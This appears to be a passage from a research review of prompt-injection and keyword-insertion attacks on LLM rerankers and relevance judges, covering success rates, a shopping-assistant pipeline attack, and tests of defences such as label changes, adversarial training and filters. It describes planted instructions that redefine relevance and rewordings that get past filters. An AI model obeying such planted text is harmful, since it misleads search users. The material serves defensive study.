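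Larger models were usually easier to mislead, most consistently in the Gemma-3 family and when the instructions redefined relevance. The pattern was less regular in the Qwen3 family, where the redefinition misled the smallest model (0.6B parameters) in 75% of pairs but the 1.7B model in only 3%. In a small test by Qian and colleagues on pages from a web search, the 70B version of Llama 3 was less affected than the 8B version.

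The overall trend likely arises because these models rank documents only by following instructions, so a model that is better at following the prompt may also be better at following a document that imitates one. Consistent with this, Gemma-3-1B was manipulated only 8% of the time on average, but it also failed to produce valid rankings and did much worse than BM25.

In the judging experiments, by contrast, the larger judges mostly ignored a false claim of relevance. The two results are compatible, because a model can check a claim against the rest of the passage but cannot check an order. A judge also grades one passage on a fixed scale, whereas a comparative ranker has to choose one of the documents, and a marker gives it an easy way to choose. Yin and colleagues left out pointwise ranking because these instructions target comparisons between documents, so it is unknown whether the instructions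 would also sway a pointwise reranker.

The newest models in these experiments, such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1-mini, came out in spring 2025, so none of the success rates are for models released in 2026.

#### Position and type of document

The larger replication found that the position of the instructions in the passage often matters, whereas Qian and colleagues concluded that it makes no difference. In pairwise ranking, the start and the end usually worked about equally well, but for Qwen3-32B the success rate of redefining relevance was 95% at the end and 58% at the start. In setwise ranking, instructions that redefined relevance did roughly 20 points better at the end than at the start for most Qwen3 models. In monoT5, by contrast, five copies of "relevant" mostly worked at the start and failed at the end.

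Yin and colleagues also tested the models on four other collections, of biomedical papers, arguments, scientific claims and encyclopedia entries. The models that were most vulnerable on web passages were also the most vulnerable on these collections (correlation 0.97), although the success rates were slightly lower. Short documents were easier to exploit than long ones, perhaps because the instructions make up a larger share of the text.

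### Effects on whole rankings

Changing a model's choice among four passages doesn't necessarily make a page of search results worse, so Yin and colleagues tested the effect on rankings directly. They had each model rerank the first 100 BM25 candidates for the 2019 queries by setwise ranking, after putting the instructions into every candidate that human assessors had graded 0 and no others. The table gives nDCG@10 for a selection of models. BM25 alone scored 0.51.

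| Model | No insertion | Task replaced: end | Task replaced: start | Relevance redefined: end | Relevance redefined: start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
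| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Averaged over all 15 models and the four kinds of insertion, nDCG@10 falls from 0.66 to 0.29. This average includes the two Flan-T5 models, whose scores do not fall, and Gemma-3-1B, whose score was already low. The other 12 models fall from 0.69 to 0.23, a loss of about two thirds. Most of them end up well below BM25, so a search engine using one of these under this attack would get better rankings without it.

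These losses are more than ten times the 0.03 to 0.04 in the comparable worst case for monoT5, even though that experiment used the most effective insertion for each passage. Instructions to a general-purpose model can do far more damage than stray template words.

The attack is also as unrealistic as the monoT5 worst case, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge. A site owner normally controls only one of the 100 pages. One altered page can take only one of the top ten places, so nDCG@10 would fall far less, but the owner only wants that page to rank first. The experiment doesn't measure how often a single altered page would rank first.

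A higher success rate on single choices also does not always mean a larger loss in ranking quality. The success rate was higher on the encyclopedia entries than on the 2019 web passages, but ranking quality fell much less. Yin and colleagues suggest that models that rank well to begin with have more quality to lose.

### Why Flan-T5 resists and monoT5 does not

Flan-T5 is a version of T5 that Google trained further to follow written instructions for many tasks. The two sizes tested in the replication had average success rates of 3.2% and 3.3%, compared with 83.6% for Qwen3-32B. Flan-T5's averages exclude listwise ranking, where it produced no valid output, while Qwen3-32B's average includes it. On the eight conditions that both completed, Qwen3-32B averaged 88.5%.

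Qwen3-32B is also about ten times larger than the larger Flan-T5 model. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B are closer in size, and they average 56% and 46% on the same eight conditions, still far above Flan-T5's 3%. Any added text might change Flan-T5's choice about that often, and its rankings even improved slightly when the non-relevant passages contained instructions. The instructions probably acted only as irrelevant text that slightly lowered those passages in its rankings.

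Yin and colleagues attribute the resistance mainly to the architecture. T5 models have an encoder that processes the whole input in both directions, while Qwen, Gemma and Llama process text from left to right and may give more weight to what comes last. They add that T5's original training, which involved filling gaps in a text, may have trained it to detect passages that don't fit. They did not test either explanation. Flan-T5 also differs from the other models in age, training data and the kind of instructions it was trained on, and any of these differences could contribute to the resistance.

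monoT5 has the same encoder and decoder as Flan-T5, and yet "relevant:" raised 78% of passages in its base version. This looks like a contradiction, but the experiments differ in too many ways for that:

| | monoT5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | One to five copies of a word or short phrase | Several sentences of instructions |
| Training after T5 | True/false answers on MS MARCO | Written instructions for many tasks |
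| Ranking task | Score one passage | Choose among two or four passages |
| What counts as success | Gaining at least one place among 1,000 | Becoming the model's first choice |

The last row may matter most, because a tiny shift in score is enough to move a passage past one neighbour in a list of 1,000 but rarely reverses a choice between two passages of different quality. Inserted words might affect Flan-T5 as strongly as they affect monoT5, and the pairwise test would hardly show it.

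Training could also give monoT5 and Flan-T5 opposite weaknesses. monoT5 was not fine-tuned to follow instructions, so an instruction inside a passage should have little effect on its scores. But it learned to make fine distinctions between passages from a single dataset, and may have picked up odd preferences for certain words. Two experiments would settle much of this. One would insert "relevant:" into passages that a Flan-T5 scores one at a time, and the other would insert the instructions into passages for monoT5.

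So the architecture can't be a general protection against inserted text. The evidence supports only the claim that these two Flan-T5 models ignore these particular instructions when they compare passages.

### Whether altered pages reach the reranker

All the ranking experiments above guaranteed the altered passages a place among the candidates. Yin, Wang and colleagues removed that guarantee in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (May 2026). They built a three-stage shopping assistant. BM25 or an embedding model finds ten products, Qwen3-8B reranks them listwise, and the same model reads the top five and recommends three. For each test, they altered the description of the product the reranker had originally ranked tenth, then reran the whole search.

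They compared seven methods on 200 queries for each of the two retrievers. One adds a fixed instruction, the redefinition of relevance from Qian and colleagues. Three use a language model to write persuasive text and improve it over several rounds. The other three use the model's gradients to find effective strings of tokens. The table shows how many altered products got through each stage, with BM25 first and the embedding model second. The last row averages the three gradient methods.

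| Inserted text | Among the ten candidates | In the reranker's top five | Among the three recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 50.5% / 68.0% | 15.5% / 25.5% | 12.0% / 17.5% |
| Written by a model, as a review | 89.5% / 95.0% | 61.0% / 61.5% | 46.5% / 47.0% |
| Written by a model, as reasoning | 91.0% / 98.5% | 62.5% / 72.5% | 48.0% / 59.0% |
| Written by a model, by tree search | 89.5% / 87.0% | 40.5% / 45.5% | 39.5% / 41.0% |
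| Found with gradients | 73% / 77% | 3% / 5% | 1% / 1% |

When the researchers guaranteed the product a place among the candidates, the fixed instruction brought it into the reranker's top five in 65% of cases with BM25's candidates and 73.5% with the embedding model's. Without the guarantee, these figures fell to 15.5% and 25.5%. Much of the drop occurs in the first stage, where the added text dilutes the words and meaning that matched the query. Template words lower a passage's BM25 rank in a similar way.

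The reasoning-style text did best because it repeats the query several times, so both retrievers tend to favour it. Of the seven methods, only this one produced more recommendations in the full system than when products were guaranteed a place. In effect it combines persuasion with query words, so its writer has to know the query. The fixed instruction was the only method that relied on neither the query nor the model, and it lost the most products at the first stage.

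Once a page reaches the reranker, reranking tends to make the attack more successful. In a separate test with the candidates held fixed, adding reranking raised the share of successful recommendations by an average of 16.5 percentage points across the seven methods.

The short candidate list probably exaggerates how many products the first stage filters out. A product that slips from 10th to 15th place in the first stage drops out here, but it would survive in a system that reranks 100 candidates. On average, 88.5% of products that started in sixth place survived the first stage, compared with 79.9% of those that started in tenth. Yin and colleagues also used only one language model and only product listings, whose short texts leave little room to hide an instruction.

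## Tests of remedies: new prompts, further training and filters

The first-stage retriever drops some altered pages, but a search company can't count on it to drop them all. The company can also change the reranker's prompt, train the reranker differently, or clean up documents before scoring them. Parry and colleagues left these remedies to future work, and there seems to be no published test of how inserted label or template words affect a reranker before and after a remedy is applied. The existing experiments had other aims, and they give a better idea of each remedy's drawbacks than of how well it would work.

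### New label words

An obvious first remedy is to replace "true" and "false" with words that no site owner would guess. In 2020, Nogueira and colleagues trained T5-base with seven label pairs to test whether it ranks well partly because it learned the meanings of its output words in pretraining. If so, odd labels should make its ranking worse.

They trained each version on 1,000 or 10,000 relevant query-passage pairs and an equal number of non-relevant ones, and repeated this five times with different samples. They also trained each version once on all 530,000 relevant pairs. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO's development queries, where BM25 alone scores 0.184.

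| Relevant / non-relevant | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 530,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| true / false | 0.254 | 0.294 | 0.374 |
| yes / no | 0.218 | 0.301 | 0.378 |
| false / true | 0.243 | 0.282 | 0.374 |
| hot / cold | 0.240 | 0.246 | 0.375 |
| apple / orange | 0.206 | 0.260 | 0.376 |
| hot / orange | 0.194 | 0.242 | 0.377 |
| two word fragments | 0.179 | 0.228 | 0.377 |

With all the training data, the choice of labels makes no real difference. Even the reversed pair, where "false" means relevant, does as well as the original. Nogueira and colleagues reported 0.340 for the reversed labels and 0.355 for the normal ones in their March 2020 preprint, but the published results don't show that gap. Small differences between single training runs probably mean little.

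With less training data, the choice of label matters. At 10,000 pairs, the meaningless fragments improve on BM25 by 60% less than "true" and "false" do, and at 1,000 pairs they do slightly worse than BM25. A company with plenty of training data could therefore adopt an arbitrary label by retraining, which took 12 hours on one Google TPU for the base model and 160 hours for the 3B model. A company with a few thousand examples would also get worse rankings, unless it chose a natural pair such as "yes" and "no", which is easy to guess.

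#### What a secret label would protect

None of these seven models was tested with inserted words, so their resistance can only be inferred. A writer who doesn't know that "hot" stands for relevant has no reason to put "hot" on a page. But if the model tends to echo its label, replacing "true" with "hot" only changes which word it echoes. Anyone who learned the new word from a leak, or by trying words and watching a page's rank, could exploit that tendency again. Word fragments have the same problem, because they also occur inside ordinary words.

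The results on monoT5 suggest that changing the label words would also leave most of the effect in place. In the base model, inserting the label word "true" lowered the average passage's rank, while "relevant:" and "information:", which are not label words, raised it by more than 40 places. Renaming the template's "Relevant:" might weaken the effect of inserting "relevant:", but "information" is not in the template.

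The reversed model would still be a useful test of the echo. If a reranker echoes its labels, "false" should raise a passage's score in the reversed model and lower it in the normal one. If a word has the same effect in both models, the labels are not the cause.

#### Why the prompt can't simply change at search time

A company can't switch monoT5 to new labels without retraining it. Fine-tuning trained the model to raise "true" above "false" after a relevant passage in one particular template. It didn't train the model to raise "hot" above "cold", so the difference between the "hot" and "cold" scores would carry little information about relevance. The model would probably perform more like T5 before fine-tuning, which ranked passages far worse than BM25 in Braga's tests. Nogueira and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each label pair.

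The formula that turns the model's output into a score is easier to change. In the published paper, the probability of "true" over the whole vocabulary gives a mean reciprocal rank of 0.379, almost the same as the 0.381 of the usual two-word formula. The preprint had reported a value close to zero for this alternative, and the raw score of "true" alone still gives only 0.026. Switching from the two-word formula to the whole-vocabulary one is unlikely to help against insertions, because the fine-tuned model presumably gives very little probability to words other than those two. The two formulas should therefore produce nearly the same ranking, with or without inserted text.

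A company can change the prompt immediately if it ranks with a general-purpose language model that hasn't been fine-tuned. It could even vary the wording from one search to the next, so that no single phrase matched the prompt every time. GPT-4 made fewer errors with some of the judging prompts that Alaofi and colleagues tried, but those prompts differed mainly in procedure, so the results don't show whether different vocabulary would help.

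### Reserved tokens in place of words

BERT-style rerankers don't need template words, because reserved tokens and segment embeddings mark off the query and the passage. As *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* explains, each token enters the network as the sum of three learned vectors:

$$x = e_{\text{token}} + e_{\text{segment}} + e_{\text{position}}$$

The segment vector has two possible values, one for the query and one for the passage. The word "relevant" therefore has a different input vector in a query than in a passage, even apart from its position. T5 has no segment vector to show which of the two a word came from.

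BERT computes its score from the final vector *T* of the reserved token that opens the input:

$$s = \text{softmax}(TW + b)_1$$

*W* is a table of numbers with one column for "relevant" and one for "non-relevant", and *b* is a pair of constants. *W* starts with random values, and fine-tuning adjusts them using only the ranking data, so neither column corresponds to a word in the vocabulary.

Learning *W* from scratch takes a lot of data. In experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, BERT-base did worse than BM25 when trained on 1,000 relevant pairs, while T5-base beat BM25 by 0.07. With 10,000 pairs, BERT was still 0.09 behind T5. They attribute the gap to the random starting values of *W*, although T5-base is also twice as large as BERT-base and learned from different text. With the full training set, the difference is small, with BERT-large scoring 0.372 and T5-base 0.381. For a company with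 enough data, a numerical output is a practical way to remove label words.

T5 lacked reserved separators because its developers described every task in plain text, with phrases such as "translate English to German:". Engineers can add reserved tokens, but these have no meaning until the model is trained to use them. Braga's Light-MonoT5 ranked somewhat worse with three new tokens than with the ordinary words, though almost all of the model's other weights stayed fixed in that experiment.

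#### Copies and synonyms

Retraining monoT5 with reserved tokens in place of "Query:", "Document:" and "Relevant:" would prevent a page from reproducing the cue that comes before the model's answer, though the page could still contain the word "relevant". This protection works only if the tokenizer treats the name of a reserved token as ordinary characters when it appears on a page.

Reserved tokens would not stop words that raise scores for other reasons. Electra has reserved tokens, and "relevant:" affected it much less than monoT5 base, but "pertinent" and "important" still raised its passages by more than 25 places. Synonyms are ordinary text, and a reranker can't rank passages without letting ordinary text affect their scores.

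It is also unclear how much of Electra's smaller response to "relevant:" comes from its separators, since it and T5 differ in many other ways. Training T5 on the same data with reserved tokens in place of the template's words, and then inserting "relevant:" and "information:", would isolate the template's effect. If both phrases still raised scores, the template's words could not be the main cause.

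### Further training

More ordinary relevance training is not an obvious fix, because that kind of training produced the vulnerable monoT5. The model went through its training data about ten times, and none of the passages contained deliberate insertions. Such training penalizes a preference for "relevant:" only when it leads to wrong answers on those ordinary passages.

Training for longer can also make a reranker less general. Nogueira and colleagues tested their models after one, two, four and ten passes through the data. On MS MARCO, the two larger models kept improving overall, while the base model showed signs of overtraining. On a collection of news articles, all three models did. The experiment did not measure how the models respond to inserted words, but it gives no reason to expect that more training on the same data would remove those responses.

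#### Adding altered passages to the training data

Adversarial training shows the model altered text and penalises it for being misled. In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues compared several versions by training retrievers, rerankers and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Their reranker was the small Qwen3 model with a numerical output. They asked it how relevant the document was to the query, in a prompt that marked the two parts with "Query:" and "Document:". The prompt therefore had template words but no label words.

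The ordinary part of the training compares one relevant passage with seven non-relevant ones for the same query. For most kinds of altered text, Tamber and colleagues added a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{rank}} + w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(q,d') - s(q,d)\big)^2$$

Here *s* is the score, *d* the original passage, *d′* the altered one and *w* the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless the alteration raises the score. Passages with the query inserted need a different rule, because matching the query is a legitimate reason for a higher score. For these passages, the penalty applies only if a non-relevant passage with the inserted query scores higher than the relevant passage.

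Tamber and colleagues tried five kinds of training separately. The first used typos and simple word edits, the second used token swaps chosen with the model's gradients, and the third used inserted sentences and queries. The fourth shifted the tokens' vectors slightly in whatever direction made the ranking worse, and the fifth taught the model to give paraphrases similar scores. They also tried combining the first four.

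Some attacks used a search procedure that kept editing a non-relevant passage until it ranked first among 100 candidates. Others inserted an unrelated sentence or a query without any search. An unrelated sentence succeeded if it raised the score of a perfectly relevant passage at all, and a query succeeded if it moved a non-relevant passage into first place. The table gives the success rates for rerankers trained at medium strength, and its last column gives the average nDCG@10 on 12 collections.

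| Training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent word swaps | Unrelated sentence | Query | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% | 3.08% | 0.615 |
| Typos and word edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% | 3.05% | 0.621 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% | 2.96% | 0.615 |
| Shifted vectors | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% | 3.29% | 0.622 |
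| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.619 |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% | 98.3% | 94.5% | 21.1% | 2.57% | 0.623 |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% | 0.624 |

Training on inserted text almost eliminates successful insertions, even though the test used different sentences from those in training. It does not protect against other kinds of attack. A model trained this way is slightly easier to mislead with edits and swaps than the ordinary model, and training on edits and swaps does almost nothing against inserted sentences. At its weakest setting, training on typos raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 28.9%.

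The high success rates in the first three columns are less worrying than they look, because the search could score 256 versions of a passage at each of 512 steps. That is about 131,000 versions, far more than a site owner could try on a live search engine. Tamber and colleagues therefore also counted the edits needed. The combined training raised the average from 122 to 273 for typos and word edits, and from 62 to 151 for gradient-guided swaps.

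They also show that a weak test can make a model look safe. After strong training on typos, one of their retrievers failed in only 9% of cases under a smaller search, but in 78% under the full one. Similarly, even if a repaired monoT5 resisted the 21 phrases from 2024, other phrases might still work.

#### Whether this would stop label words

The attacks did not include label or template words. A phrase such as "relevant:" repeated five times partly resembles both an inserted sentence and the duplicated words in the typo training. Protection transferred poorly from one kind of attack to another, so such a phrase may still affect the combined model's scores.

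The penalty would suit these insertions because engineers could add "relevant:" to training passages and penalise any rise in the score without knowing the query. They would also have to include many other phrases, since a model trained only on the words in its prompt might still give higher scores to passages containing "information:". A fair test would train on some phrases and evaluate on the rest.

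#### Effect on ranking quality

On average, the adversarial training did not harm the rankings, and most versions improved them slightly. But with training on inserted text, nDCG@10 fell from 0.786 to 0.776 on the 2019 TREC queries and from 0.772 to 0.764 on the 2020 queries. At the strongest setting, it fell to 0.759 and 0.730. Gains elsewhere, especially on a set of claims about climate change, offset much of these losses.

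These losses are probably partly chance, because the weakest setting did worse than the medium one on both sets of TREC queries. The combined model scored 0.781 and 0.778, close to the ordinary model, so it looks like the better choice for a search company. Training it took about 40 hours on four Nvidia H100 processors, which most companies can afford. But the reranker has only 0.6 billion parameters, and Tamber and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on a larger one.

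### Filters

A filter removes suspicious text before scoring and leaves the reranker unchanged. The simplest kind deletes every word on a list, such as the words of the prompt, but it misses synonyms and longer words, which can work better than the listed ones. In Parry and colleagues' tests on Electra, "relevancy" raised passages by 27.6 places in 2019 and 30.9 in 2020, compared with 6.9 and 5.4 for "relevant:". A filter that matched only the whole word "relevant" would catch "relevant:" but miss "relevancy".

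The list could include more words, but the right ones depend on the model. "Information:" worked best on the small monoT5, and "important" was among the best on the 3B model. Both are common on legitimate pages. A filter that demoted every page containing "important" would also demote safety warnings and medicine leaflets. Deleting the word from the reranker's input is milder, but it can also do harm when the word is part of the topic. For instance, "relevant cost" is a standard accounting term, and people who search for it need pages that contain it.

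A limit on repetition should cause fewer false alarms, since ordinary text rarely has the same word five times in a row. It would catch the most effective insertions on monoT5 base, where gains generally grew with the number of copies. But some insertions worked with a single copy. In the 3B model, one "bar" at the start of a passage raised it 12.8 places on the 2020 queries.

Parry and colleagues also point out that search engines have traditionally used many signals to fight spam, which is harder when one neural model determines the ranking. A company could combine monoT5's score with the BM25 score, which falls when a writer adds words that are not in the query. Nogueira and colleagues tried this combination on long documents and left BM25 out because it did not improve the rankings. They were not testing protection against inserted words, and the combination might be worth using for that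 purpose even if it doesn't improve rankings.

#### Language models as filters

A language model can also act as the filter by reading each passage and deleting whatever looks like an injection. In July 2026, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues tested one such filter, PromptArmor, in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. They used it to clean passages for two open-weight relevance judges, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

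In one test, researchers inserted either the query or an instruction into passages from TREC 2022. The inserted text was in Arabic, English, Hebrew, Irish, Russian, Swahili, Thai or Vietnamese. They then counted false positives, meaning passages that the judge rated higher than human assessors had.

Without the filter, the effect of an instruction varied greatly by language. GPT-OSS had a false-positive rate of 69% with English instructions but 18% with Swahili ones, which is no higher than for unaltered passages. For Qwen3, Russian instructions were the most effective, at 62%. The rates for inserted queries varied less, from 25% to 31% for GPT-OSS and from 30% to 38% for Qwen3. A list of suspicious English words would miss most of these insertions, and Vo and colleagues consider it impractical to maintain lists for every language.

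They also tried to get past the filter with reworded versions of the query and with passages that resemble an answer but aren't relevant. The table shows false-positive rates averaged over the eight languages.

| Inserted text | GPT-OSS, no filter | GPT-OSS, filter | Qwen3, no filter | Qwen3, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% or 22% | not reported | 23% or 26% | not reported |
| Query | 28.0% | 19.5% | 34.3% | 28.6% |
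| Instruction | 31.1% | 20.4% | 47.5% | 28.9% |
| Reworded query | not reported | 19.9% | not reported | 27.9% |
| Distracting text | not reported | 20.9% | not reported | 31.6% |

Vo and colleagues give two different rates for unaltered passages, one in their text and one in their results table, so both appear here.

They conclude that existing defences fail. They report that the standard filter usually doesn't recognise a pasted query as an attack, and that a version that looks for queries removes nearly all exact copies but misses some reworded ones. Their conclusion is plausible, because writers can respond to a filter for one kind of insertion by trying another.

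The reported results support a weaker conclusion. With the filter, GPT-OSS returns to about its normal error rate for every kind of insertion. Qwen3 remains roughly 2 to 9 percentage points above its normal rate, depending on the insertion and on which baseline is correct. Without unfiltered results for reworded queries and distracting text, we can't tell how much the filter reduced their effect.

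The filter itself may cause some of the remaining errors, because it sometimes deleted or changed legitimate content when a passage contained no clear injection. Vo and colleagues did not report error rates for unaltered passages after filtering, which would have shown how much damage this does. Some of the damage may appear as underrating. GPT-OSS underrated 3% of unaltered passages according to the results table, or 5% according to the text, and 4% to 8% of passages after filtering. A site owner could lose rank because a filter removed part of an honest page.

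None of these insertions consisted of label or template words. A language model would probably leave in a stray "important" or "relevant" because, unlike an instruction, it doesn't look out of place in a passage. Long runs of such words should be easier to detect. Looking for them would also take less computation than looking for inserted queries, because the words don't depend on the query. A company could check each document once, when adding it to the index, whereas a filter for inserted queries has to reread the candidates for every search.
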